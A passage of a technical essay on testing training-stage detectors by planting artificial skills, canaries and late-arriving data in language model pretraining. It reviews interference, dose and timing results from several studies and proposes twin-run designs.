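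The researchers also compared some finetuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and finetuning. The narrow subject of the finetuning was still about as easy to identify. The artificial signal had masked the much broader change from chat training. If something similar happened in pretraining, a detector might report the planted sums and miss a natural transition that happened at the same time. A team could use the twin run to check whether alarms for natural transitions disappear when the sums are present.

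The likely cause is that every document in a narrow dataset has the same theme, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time, even in texts about something else. When the researchers removed this constant shift, the models did worse on the finetuning documents, but two of the three did better on ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces that a planted fact leaves in a model. In one experiment, researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added different amounts of web text. As few as 4,000 web documents substantially weakened the traces. With 40,000, a language model could no longer reliably name the subject, and with 80,000, adding the average activation difference barely steered the text towards it. Slocum and colleagues used an equal mixture in their study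 of implanted beliefs, so their test of probes was less artificial than the results for unmixed data would suggest.

When a skill is planted at a dose of 0.1 per cent, the training data contains 999 ordinary tokens for every planted one, far more dilution than in the most diluted finetuning mixture, which had two web documents per finetuning document. The constant shift is therefore probably much weaker for skills planted in pretraining. The comparison is loose, however, because the finetuned models had already learned ordinary text, while a model in pretraining is still learning it.

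In one model, the smallest dilution with web text reduced the traces to the background level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models showed a milder version of this trade-off. So if a detector finds less after dilution, the signal may be subtler, or the model may have learned less. For planted skills, the team can tell these apart by testing whether the model still learned the skill.

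The researchers caution that language models did much of the grading, which introduces noise. They also don't fully understand what produces the traces and cannot rule out other artefacts that remain after mixing. They are still optimistic about using deliberately altered models to test comparison tools, provided the designs become harder and more realistic.

### Planted strings in privacy tests

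Privacy researchers use canaries, which closely resemble planted skills. A canary is a string added to training data to test whether a model memorises it. The researchers then try to tell from the trained model's behaviour which texts it saw. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) compared several kinds of canary while pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in a run that also contained nine other experiments.

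They added the canaries to the ends of everyday dialogues, with 4,000 dialogues for each variant. Some canaries used a token that is rare in ordinary text, some used the tokens to which an existing model gave the lowest probability at that point, and some used random tokens. The canaries were 1, 8 or 32 tokens long, and each dialogue appeared 1, 4 or 16 times in the training data.

Dialogues with rare tokens were the easiest to recognise afterwards, followed by those with low-probability tokens and then those with random ones. Rare tokens gave some signal even when the dialogue appeared only once or four times, while the other two kinds gave a significant signal only at 16 repetitions. The order was the same in an earlier study of canaries planted during finetuning, so at least this ranking carried over from finetuning to pretraining.

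In a separate comparison, Bordt and Pawelczyk looked only at material the model had seen once. A watermark, made by adding random noise to the input embeddings of some training texts, gave the strongest signal, and a single rare token gave the second strongest. The standard test, which looks for unusually low loss, could not distinguish ordinary text seen once from text the model had never seen. A team that had checked its methods only on watermarks and rare tokens might have concluded that one exposure was enough to detect any text.

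Rare tokens were easier to detect than low-probability tokens, even though the latter were the most surprising ones available to a very similar model, so surprise alone does not explain the order of the three kinds. One possible reason is that little else in the training data changes a rare token's embedding, so a few examples have a lasting effect on it. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not test this explanation. If it is right, a team that wants a less conspicuous planted skill should consider how much other training its tokens receive, as well as how unlikely they are in context.

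These results don't show whether the signal from ordinary text was weak because the model retained less of that text or because it retained just as much in a form that was harder to detect.

Conspicuous canaries are useful to privacy researchers, who want to test the worst case. If a test finds no trace of even a rare token, it probably won't find traces of ordinary text either. Users of a stage detector instead need to know the weakest change it can find, and success on a strong canary is little evidence of that.

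Industrial monitoring offers a more distant comparison. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applied the same kinds of artificial disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop, and compared 11 fault detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Detection rates did not carry over from the simulator to the test loop, and the detectors' ranking carried over only weakly. Because the simulator and the loop ran different processes, the study cannot show that simulation itself caused the gap.

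### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have scored the same stage detector on both planted and natural transitions in one training run. Such a test would keep the noise, checkpoint spacing and alarm threshold the same for both, so none of these could explain why a detector found the planted skill but missed the natural transition.

A first version need not be expensive. A team could repeat one of Chen, Luo and Pan's runs with Pythia-14M and plant three-digit addition in invented digits from step 3,000, with a different dose in each copy of the run. It would fix the detector's threshold beforehand, then record whether the detector found the induction heads, the digit positions and the carrying, and how far each reported date was from the measured one. POLCA has already run on a larger model, but its English test took readings only every 200 steps. That would give four intervals during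 the main rise of the induction heads, between steps 1,200 and 2,000. Readings every 20 steps, as in the arithmetic test, would give 40.

Finding enough natural transitions is difficult. Besides induction heads, the team might use a grammatical ability whose acquisition it could date with a separate test. Even if the detector found both, its success rate would remain very uncertain, because two hits out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 22 per cent. The sample would also be biased towards conspicuous transitions, since researchers know about induction heads and the sudden gains in grammar because these changes were abrupt enough to notice. To test the detector on subtler transitions, the team would need another way to establish that a change took place, such as suppressing a component and measuring which later abilities fail to appear.

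## Does the planted data change the rest of the training run?

The remaining worry is that the sums take up training data and capacity, and so shift the natural transitions a detector is supposed to follow. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Bordt and Pawelczyk, who could compare the run containing their canaries with a nearly identical run that had no experiments in it.

### Ten experiments in one run

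The model trained on 210 billion tokens, and the ten simultaneous experiments altered 3.7 billion of them, or 1.8 per cent. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared it with OLMo-2-1B, an openly published model with the same architecture and starting parameters. Apart from the altered text, the two models trained on the same batches in the same order.

The models trained with and without the experiments ended up very similar. Loss on text neither had seen was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without. On 10,000 test questions that the experiments had not touched, accuracy was 55.15 per cent with them and 55.51 per cent without. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The training losses also rose and fell together from batch to batch, even after 70 per cent of the run, but this is weaker evidence because both models had the same batches and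 some batches are harder than others for any model.

One of the ten experiments planted a skill much like the modular sums. It replaced 0.09 per cent of the training data with 500,000 artificial school maths problems that use arithmetic modulo 23. Accuracy rose from 39 to nearly 100 per cent on new one-step problems and from 16 to 79 per cent on new two-step problems. This small amount of data therefore taught the model a good deal without visibly changing its average loss.

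The altered text made up 1.8 per cent of the run, but about 2.6 billion of its 3.7 billion tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the rest, so other material made up only about 0.55 per cent. Most of it was spread evenly through training, which avoids the abrupt start of a skill planted at step 10,000. There was only one pair of runs, so nobody can tell how much the two would have differed with another seed.

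### A test for interference

Bordt and Pawelczyk were mainly worried that the experiments would affect each other. They call a set of experiments independent if each one's result has the same probability distribution whichever of the others are in the run. Let Y_i^S be the result of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Independence requires that

Y_i^{i} and Y_i^({i} ∪ T)

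have the same distribution for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. With ten experiments there are 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train.

Their shortcut starts from an existing checkpoint. They train it for 100 steps with about 1 per cent of the data replaced by material from a single experiment j, then measure the results of all the experiments. The change in result i,

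Y_i^{j} − Y_i^∅,

fills one cell of a table, where ∅ stands for no experiments. Repeating this for every j fills the table. The diagonal shows how much each experiment affects its own result, and the other cells show how much it affects the rest. A final row records what happens when all the experiments are present together.

The researchers checked that the method can find interference by trying it on ten standard benchmarks that they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. In their own experiments, the effects of one experiment on another were all small and not significant. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

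In further tests they varied the dose from 0.001 to 5 per cent. To allow for noise, they recorded each score 20 times while the model trained for 2,000 steps on unaltered data, and counted an effect only if it exceeded the full range of those readings. No experiment affected an unrelated one by that much, although a dose of 5 per cent slightly raised the loss on ordinary text. If the noise is normally distributed, though, the range of 20 readings averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so the test could miss moderate effects.

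The method would also miss slow effects of planted data. Bordt and Pawelczyk could not use it for one of their experiments, which removed certain texts from the whole run, because leaving those texts out for 100 steps has no measurable effect. The method measures scores, so a stage-detector team would have to adapt it to measure when transitions happen. The team could start from a checkpoint saved just before a natural transition, train one copy with planted data and one without, and continue until both have gone through the transition.

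### Insertions in the Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with inserted text and one without, to study how models memorise sensitive material. The insertions included book passages, biographies and test questions, some repeated up to 256 times. The researchers placed each insertion between two ordinary documents and trimmed the sequence back to its usual length, so the rest of the training data stayed almost the same. The insertions totalled 80 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set of 100 billion tokens.

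Wei and colleagues trained three more one-billion-parameter models, each with only one group of insertions: copyrighted-style text, private information or test questions. On its own group, each model behaved like the one that had received all three. They acknowledge that this comparison checks broad groups and cannot rule out interference between individual texts. They also found no loss of general ability in the models with insertions.

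Planted data can change the abilities closest to it even when general scores stay the same. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. Models trained on some of its questions did worse on the ones they had not seen. Accuracy on unseen questions also fell in a few versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, and rose slightly on a test of factual knowledge.

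Six further models received the insertions during only part of training. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the final model had forgotten them. When they came in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had received them throughout. These runs measured memory for the inserted text, not its effect on other abilities. But if skills fade as memorised texts do, a model will lose the planted skill after the team stops supplying the sums, and the team will have to date that loss too.

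### Small additions with larger effects

Wei and colleagues kept their insertions small partly because of a 2022 result. According to Wei and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues found that a language model's performance can fall significantly when a substantial share of its training text (more than 3 per cent in those experiments) is repeated. This could matter for planted skills, which often involve heavy repetition. Only 9,409 sums exist modulo 97, so if they made up 0.1 per cent of a run of 100 billion tokens, each would appear more than 2,000 times. The repeated share would still be far below 3 per cent.

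Later results suggest that the damage does not depend only on how much of the training data is repeated. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. In one run, a model with 410 million parameters saw 1.28 million biographies about 50 times each. The biographies made up a fifth of its training data, yet its loss on web text was only 0.001 higher than without them. Their wording and sentence order changed each time, which may have made the repetition less harmful than exact copies.

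Synthetic data can also help later training. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, trained models on artificial sequences for 500 steps before any natural text. The sequences, generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters, looked like noise but had hidden regularities. When 15 per cent of the natural text was deliberately replaced with random tokens, a billion-parameter model that had gone through the artificial stage needed 49 per cent fewer natural tokens to reach the same loss as one that had not. The artificial stage used 65 million tokens and was only 2 per cent as long as the natural training.

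The benefit took time to appear. Models trained with the artificial stage gradually learned to attend less to links between corrupted tokens, mostly during later training. A short block of synthetic data can therefore change how a model learns long after the block ends.

A single planted skill would probably do much less. Guo and colleagues saw little benefit when they used sequences from only one or ten of the small networks, and almost none from purely random tokens. Putting the block at the very start probably mattered too, since *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found no significant gain on natural language from synthetic data mixed evenly through training. With 30 per cent corruption, 100 steps of artificial data made the final model slightly worse, 200 made no difference and 500 helped, so a team can't assume that halving the amount of planted data will halve its effect on the rest of the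 run.

### How much planted data does a model need?

The obvious way to limit disturbance is to keep the dose low, but the model may then not learn the planted material. Gu and colleagues measured the percentage of facts about the invented people that their models could recall after training on 32 billion tokens, where guessing would give 0.44 per cent.

| Biographies' share of training data | 70M parameters, 320,000 biographies | 410M parameters, 1.28 million biographies |
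|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.39% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.42% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 0.45% |
| 40% | 40.4% | about 80% |
| 45% | 58.1% | not tested |

The smaller model's figures are averages over three seeds, whose results differed by only about 3 points. The larger model went from chance to about 80 per cent between two neighbouring doses.

Gu and colleagues turn their explanation, competition for limited capacity, into a formula. Suppose a model can store M bits of information. Let r be the biographies' share of the data, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and F(M) the lowest loss on web text that a model of that capacity can reach. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the overall loss by rp. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by (1 − r)|F′(M)|, where F′ is the slope of F. The model does best to store the biographies only if

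rp > (1 − r)|F′(M)|.

If web loss follows the power law F(M) = C + A · M^−α, where M is model size, its slope shrinks in proportion to M^−(α+1), so larger models should store rarer facts. In a separate experiment with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the lowest frequency at which models learned a fact fell in proportion to M^−1.15. The theory predicted an exponent of −1.28.

By this account, a model that stores planted facts gives up some knowledge of web text, but the measurements only partly support that. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million, and its loss on web text was 0.001 higher than without biographies. When Gu and colleagues cut the set to 720,000, each biography appeared more often, the model recalled 40 per cent of the facts, and the loss was 0.020 higher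 than without biographies. But with 800,000 biographies, the loss was 0.021 higher and the model recalled only 1.2 per cent of the facts. It may have used capacity on the biographies without storing enough to answer questions, or something else may have differed between the runs, which were not repeated.

Biographies are an extreme case because the model must store each fact separately. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model can store about 2 bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for the 70-million-parameter model. Memorising the answer to every sum modulo 97 would take only 9,409 × log₂ 97, or about 62,000 bits, and learning a general rule for the sums should take fewer.

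Models can also learn rules at far lower doses. In another of their experiments, examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers made up roughly 0.01 per cent of the training tokens, and a 70-million-parameter model then got 60 per cent of new cases right. That share is thousands of times smaller than the one needed for the biographies. The modular sums should be closer to this case. But if a team plants a large body of invented facts, any dose big enough for the model to learn them may also affect the rest of the run.

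### Equal loss, different dates

Most of this evidence concerns average loss or test scores, usually at the end of training. Neither shows whether other transitions happened at the same time, which is what matters for a stage detector.

Suppose a natural ability lowers the loss by 0.3 nats on 1 per cent of tokens, along the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^((t − c)/500)), where t is the training step and c is the midpoint of the drop. If the planted data delays the ability by 500 steps, the average losses of the runs with and without that data differ by at most about 0.0007 nats, and the difference disappears once both models have the ability. Guo and colleagues found that the final loss of models with 160 million parameters trained on clean text varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002, so nobody would notice the delay in a plot of average loss. On the affected tokens alone,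 the gap would reach 0.07 nats.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the planted data delays one ability by 500 steps and brings forward an equally important one by 500, the average loss may barely change. Timing can change without a lasting difference, as it did with induction heads. When Chen, Luo and Pan made them form earlier or later, the heads still ended up with similar scores.

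Work on the order of training data suggests that the timing of a run's stages may be easier to change than their sequence. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same text samples in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. The researchers calculated 14 statistics from the parameters at each checkpoint, such as their overall size, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. This model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and estimates the state at each checkpoint.

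The runs went through the same sequence of states whatever the order of the data, and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. Sorting the entire training set is a much stronger intervention than planting one token in a thousand, so this is some reassurance that a small planted skill won't create or remove a broad phase. It isn't conclusive, because Elgaar and Amiri fitted one five-state model to all the runs together, and a small new phase might be absorbed into one of the five. Narrower stages can disappear, as the position stage did when Chan and colleagues planted country comparisons at a dose of 1 per cent. A change in the time spent in each state would also move the dates a detector has to find.

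### Twin runs and the noise floor

To measure such shifts, a team can train twin runs and record when the same natural transitions occur in each. It also needs to know the noise floor, which is how much those times vary between seeds when nothing is planted.

The table gives invented dates for a grammatical ability in five pairs of twins. The sums start at step 10,000.

| Seed | Date without sums | Date with sums | Shift |
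|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,300 | +300 |
| 2 | 15,600 | 16,000 | +400 |
| 3 | 14,800 | 15,000 | +200 |
| 4 | 16,200 | 16,400 | +200 |
| 5 | 15,400 | 15,800 | +400 |

The average shift is 300 steps, with a standard error of 45, so the sums almost certainly delay the ability. If the team ignored the pairing and compared the two columns as separate groups, the standard error would be about 350 and the delay would look like chance. The dates without sums have a standard deviation of about 550 steps, so the delay is only about half as large as the usual variation between seeds. A detector that works across seeds should also work despite the delay.

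A third version of each run, with other web text in place of the planted sums, would make the comparison fairer. Any change to the data, however harmless, starts small differences that can grow as training continues, so even twins with the same seed will drift apart. The team could measure how far the substitute text moves the dates. Bordt and Pawelczyk made a small comparison of this kind by restarting OLMo-2-1B with its data in a different random order. Over the first ten steps, the reordering seemed to change the loss more than their experiments did.

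Existing work gives only a rough idea of how much the timing of a transition normally varies between runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk interpret PolyPythias, a 2025 study of fifty pretraining runs with different starting parameters and data orders, as showing that training is surprisingly stable. Elgaar and Amiri use the same study for the typical timing of broad training phases. The first phase lasts until about 20 billion tokens and the second until about 200 billion. These phases are too long to show much about whether a particular ability might appear a few hundred steps earlier or later. The team would have to measure that variation for each transition it uses.

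Five seeds for each of three versions make 15 runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk's main run took 15 days on a machine with eight high-end processors, so 15 runs of that size would take the same machine more than seven months. Using a model the size of Pythia-14M would take far less compute, but the result might not hold for larger models.

Some disturbance is harmless for scoring hits, because the team can date the natural transitions in the run that contains the sums and score the detector against those dates, even if they differ from the twin's. Disturbance causes trouble when the team uses the twin to decide what caused an alarm. Suppose the sums delay a natural transition from step 13,000 to 14,000, and the detector finds it correctly in both runs. The twin has no alarm at step 14,000, so the team might wrongly credit the detector with finding modular addition. To avoid this, the team has to match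 alarms to transitions, not just to step numbers. Disturbance is also a more serious problem if the team plants the skill in a model it intends to release.

### Separability against disturbance

Critics complain both that planted skills are too separate from everything else and that they disturb the rest of training. Reducing one problem tends to worsen the other. Bordt and Pawelczyk's interference tables show both ends of the range. Their experiments, which included invented facts and strange trigger strings, did not affect each other, while results on ordinary benchmarks with overlapping content changed together.

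The trade-off follows from the same reasoning about gradients that explained why an orthogonal skill has directions of its own. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss on text that needs a natural ability k, and let g_N and g_P be the gradients on ordinary and planted text. If planted text makes up a share d of every batch, the combined gradient is (1 − d)g_N + d g_P. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, ability k then improves at

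1 + d(ρ − 1)

times its rate without planted text, where

ρ = (g_k · g_P) / (g_k · g_N).

The number ρ compares how much a planted token and an ordinary token help with ability k. Suppose the dose is 0.1 per cent and the ability would otherwise appear 5,000 steps after the planted data begins.

| ρ | Relation of planted data to the ability | Effect on its date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | orthogonal | 5 steps late |
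| 1 | as helpful as ordinary text | none |
| 100 | strongly helpful | about 450 steps early |
| −100 | strongly harmful | about 560 steps late |

An orthogonal skill affects the rest of training only by taking up a thousandth of the data, so it barely delays other abilities. It is also the easiest kind of skill for a detector to follow as the model learns it. A skill that shares its directions with natural abilities is a more realistic target, but planting it changes the point in training at which those abilities appear.

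The formula assumes that ρ stays constant, which it won't over thousands of steps, and it ignores that Adam can make even orthogonal skills affect each other. It also can't capture delayed effects like the one Guo and colleagues found. Still, a team can estimate ρ from a checkpoint before committing to a full run and use the noise floor to judge how large a value it can accept. In the example with five pairs of twins, the ability appeared about 5,400 steps after the sums began, and this timing varied by about 550 steps between seeds. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, ρ could reach about 100, positive or negative, before the shift matched that variation. At 1 per cent, the limit would be around 10. A team that wants a more entangled skill therefore has to plant less of it, but the dose must stay high enough for the model to learn the skill.

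## More naturalistic insertions and what they cost

A range of designs lies between invented notation and untouched web text. Designs closer to ordinary text remove some of the features that make a planted skill stand out, such as new symbols, separate gradient directions or a single right answer. They also make the team less certain about when the model could first have learned the skill, or from which data. The six designs below run from least to most natural. The order is a judgement, and a team could combine several of them.

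### Ordinary words at natural frequencies

The smallest change to the modular sums is to replace the 97 invented symbols with 97 common nouns, so that "river" might stand for 14 and "table" for 60. The embeddings of these words change from the start of training, so a detector can no longer pass just by flagging rows that start changing at step 10,000.

The team can also make some words more common in the sums than others. In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, which is called Zipf's law. Chan and colleagues gave the countries in their planted comparisons the uneven frequencies of natural text. In OLMo-2's training data, for example, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. If the second number in each modular sum follows Zipf's law, a model that looks only at the first number can assume that the second is the most common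 one and be right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when all numbers are equally common. It can reduce its loss on the answers to 3.66 nats, instead of 4.57, without learning the rule. The sums then have a shortcut that partly works, as many natural tasks do, and the loss drops less when the model finally learns the rule.

This design loses little certainty, because nobody else writes sums in which "river" plus "table" makes "cloud", so the exposure onset is still exact. But models already have associations with these words, as they did with the country names, when they favoured familiar countries. Learning the sums may also disturb the words' ordinary meanings. And a sentence about adding rivers to tables is still very surprising, so the design removes only the most direct cue.

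### Invented facts under feedback control

Planted material looks more natural when it is ordinary prose. For one of the ten experiments in their shared run, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about realistic but fictional subjects and used a language model to paraphrase each one 10,000 times. The paraphrases contain few unfamiliar tokens and follow no fixed template, so the wording around each fact varies as it does in normal writing, though each fact still has one right answer.

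Bordt and Pawelczyk used a control algorithm to study how often a model has to see a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm measured the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers to a set of questions, four for each text. It compared this average with a target that rose linearly from 0 to 0.08 over the 100,000 steps of training. If the average was below the target, the algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps, and if it was above, the algorithm halved the number. Doubling and halving caused temporary spikes, so the researchers limited each change to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

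The measured probability was noisy but roughly followed the target, and ended at 0.05. The model could then answer 25 per cent of relevant questions. The algorithm inserted about 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps, or 0.005 to 0.04 per cent of the training data.

With feedback, a team could influence when the model acquires something as well as when exposure begins. A target that rises in a straight line is poor for testing a stage detector, because it spreads the learning over the whole run and leaves no transition to find. The team could instead keep the target close to zero until step 40,000 and raise it to 0.08 by step 45,000. Nobody seems to have tried this. The control would be coarse, because if the dose can at most double every 1,000 steps, going from 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens takes three adjustments.

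Feedback also makes the result harder to interpret. Because the dose depends on the model's progress, a detector might react to a sudden doubling of planted text and appear to have found the learning that followed. The team could check for this by replaying the same schedule in another run with paraphrases whose facts change at random, leaving nothing consistent to learn. Different seeds would also produce different schedules. To avoid this, the team could replay one schedule for every seed, but the other runs would no longer follow the target, and it would have to measure each acquisition time separately.

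### Skills that need real knowledge

A semi-synthetic insertion helps the model only in combination with something it has learned from ordinary text. A team can make the modular sums semi-synthetic by replacing the numbers with the names of chemical elements. The first 97 elements have atomic numbers from 1 (hydrogen) to 97 (berkelium, which counts as 0 modulo 97), so carbon (6) plus oxygen (8) makes silicon (14).

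A model could still treat the names as 97 arbitrary symbols. To rule this out, the team excludes ten elements from all the planted sums and tests the model on sums that contain them. The model can get these right only if it has learned the elements' atomic numbers elsewhere. This test is stricter than the one by Chan and colleagues, who left out pairs of countries but not whole countries.

In a related test, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, 2026) built training data from single facts about how people are related and exercises that required following a chain of these relationships. Every fact appeared by itself, but they withheld some from the exercises. They then tested the model on chains that needed at least one withheld fact. With 32 people, 32 relationships and chains of two to four steps, training on a mixture of facts and exercises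 always worked better than training on either alone. Withholding more facts from the exercises lowered the best accuracy.

For a simplified model of an abstract version of the task, they also derived how much of the training weight should go to single facts. If chains have L steps and a fraction q of the facts is withheld, the best weight for a large set of facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q).

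When half the facts are withheld, this gives 0.50 for two-step chains and 0.58 for four-step chains. A team that plants both facts and exercises should therefore not use the whole dose for exercises, even if the skill it cares about is combining facts. The people in this study were invented, so the facts about them were planted too. With the elements, web text would supply the facts and the team would plant only the exercises.

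The element sums should share more gradient directions with web text than the invented symbols do, because solving them requires knowledge that models learn from web text, but nobody has measured this. The signal may also be weak, since the models that Balesni and colleagues finetuned could combine an invented fact with a real one only about 20 per cent of the time. A small model might not have learned the periodic table at all.

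This insertion makes it less certain when the model acquires the skill. The sums start at step 10,000, but if the model doesn't learn atomic numbers until step 30,000, it can't solve the withheld sums before then. A detector that reports a change at step 30,000 may have detected either the sums or the periodic table. The model in the twin run also learns the periodic table, so if the detector reports nothing in that run, the change it reported is probably related to the sums.

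### Natural items assigned at random

Questions from existing tests are natural in a way these insertions are not, because people wrote them for another purpose. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some of these questions to the training data to help correct for contamination. Test questions often end up in web text, and a model that has memorised them scores higher than its real ability warrants. The researchers correct the score by estimating the probability that each question is contaminated. To calibrate these estimates, they need questions whose status they already know.

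They tested the idea on the Hubble models, for which Wei, Godbole and colleagues had randomly assigned questions from five benchmarks to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data.

Random assignment makes the inserted and omitted questions comparable. Questions differ in difficulty, length, subject and how often they already appear on the web, but random assignment balances these features on average, along with any that nobody thought to measure. The groups will still differ a little by chance, and the team can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. With 200 questions in each group and accuracy around 50 per cent, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is 5 percentage points, so chance could not plausibly explain accuracy 30 points higher on the inserted questions.

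If the leaked questions are not a random sample, dropping them may not recover a model's true score. Suppose an uncontaminated model gets 80 per cent of a test's 250 easy questions right and 20 per cent of its 250 hard ones, for a true score of 50 per cent. Now suppose 150 questions leak into the training data and the model gets all of them right. If the leak was random, the score rises to 65 per cent, and dropping the leaked questions brings it back to about 50. If all 150 were hard questions, the score rises to 74 per cent, and dropping them only brings it down to 63 because most of the remaining questions are easy. Wei, Li and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with the Hubble models. When contamination depends on difficulty, they also have to estimate what the model would have answered without the contamination.

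Their results are some of the clearest evidence that detecting a strong planted signal does not mean a method can detect a weak one. They measured how often a simple method based on the model's loss ranked a contaminated question above a clean one, where 50 per cent is chance. On three of the benchmarks, it did so at least 99.5 per cent of the time for questions that had appeared 64 or 256 times, 69 to 72 per cent for those that had appeared 16 times, and 53 to 55 per cent for those that had appeared once. Questions from the same benchmarks were randomly assigned a number of appearances, so repetition must explain most of the difference. However, the method looked for memorised text in a finished model, not for transitions during training.

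Simple predictors were well calibrated after only ten examples, and calibration on one dataset often worked for another. A team may therefore be able to set a detector's threshold with a few convenient insertions, but those insertions would not show how well the detector finds weak signals.

Applying the design to stage detectors requires measuring how the inserted questions affect performance on the omitted ones. Wei, Li and colleagues ignore this effect because they regard it as legitimate learning, but it is the learning that matters for a stage detector. If the inserted questions teach a general skill, performance will also improve on the omitted ones, and the gap between the two groups will show only what the model memorised.

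The team should therefore randomise whole skills instead of single questions. It might collect the rules and recorded matches of 20 obscure board games and assign each game a random starting step. It could then measure how closely the detector's alarms follow the assigned steps, and repeat the measurement after shuffling the steps among the games. If the alarms follow the real assignment much more closely than almost all the shuffled ones, the insertions caused some of the alarms. This works even if the web already contains a little about some of the games, although the starting step for those games is only the point at which the additional material begins.

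### Real data that arrives late

A team can also keep real data out of the training set until a chosen step. Chen, Luo and Pan did this on a small scale when they withheld the samples that most influenced induction heads. Other researchers have introduced a whole domain late, usually to find the best time to teach it.

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained Pythia models on web text for 128 billion tokens and added computer code partway through. Their controls continued with web text alone. In the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, they varied both when the code was introduced (between 12 and 105 billion tokens) and its share of the data (between 10 and 80 per cent). They then finetuned each model on Python and measured its loss. The effect of the code's share depended on when the code was introduced.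 A share of 80 per cent gave the best results with an early start, but did much worse than 10 per cent with a start at 105 billion tokens. They suggest that the models had become less able to adapt, although the learning rate had also fallen a long way by then.

In these runs, an earlier start also meant more code in total. At a share of 80 per cent, a model that starts on code after 12 billion tokens trains on about 93 billion tokens of it, compared with 18 billion for one that starts after 105 billion. Huang and colleagues kept the total constant. They trained a model with 150 million parameters for 10,000 steps on mathematical web pages and worked solutions to maths problems. The solutions made up 20 per cent of all tokens in every run, so a later start required a higher share afterwards.

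| Steps before the solutions start | Their share afterwards | Final loss on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33.3% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Later starts gave worse results, but they also came with a higher share, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the delay. In the last row, training on ordinary mathematical web pages stopped entirely.

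Neither design could have avoided the problem. If insertion continues to the end of training, the amount of planted data equals its share multiplied by the length of training that remains, so changing the onset changes either the amount or the share. A team can keep both constant by stopping the insertion a fixed number of steps after it begins, but a skill planted early then has longer to fade before training ends. The Hubble models, for example, forgot texts that they had seen only in the first quarter of training.

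The best time to introduce specialised text also depends on how much of it there is. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a large collection is worth including from the start of training, even if the model sees it repeatedly, but a small one works better when added later. A delay that hardly affects one domain could therefore change how well a model learns another.

Real data removes the new symbols and artificial templates, and most real text has no single right continuation. But the team can no longer be sure that the model learned nothing about the domain earlier. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) used a web corpus that deliberately left out specialised sources of code and mathematics, yet estimated that about 0.3 per cent of it was still code or mathematics. That is three times the 0.1 per cent dose at which small models learned to compare countries.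 Huang and colleagues' mathematical web pages overlapped even more with the worked solutions. In a separate set of runs, a model that saw no solutions reached a loss of 1.785 on the school problems, while the best mixture reached 1.608.

A second language may not be a cleanly separate skill to plant. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) studied models that encountered a second language at different points in training. Its results are consistent with language models being good at transferring what they have learned and prone to forgetting it. If French grammar draws on what a model has learned from English, the model has part of the skill before it sees any French. Its English may also get worse as its French improves, and a detector could react to either change.

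### Natural transitions with predictable dates

The most natural control involves no insertion at all, only a transition whose date the team can predict. The best candidate is the formation of induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of text sequences in each step) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens in each sequence). In each run they tracked the head that most strongly attended to the token to be copied. They fitted a series of straight lines to its score and took the first bend as the date of emergence. The step at which this happened was approximately

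U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, the heads should begin to form at about step 2,800, after 46 million tokens. The number of parameters did not significantly affect when they formed. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds gave similar formation times.

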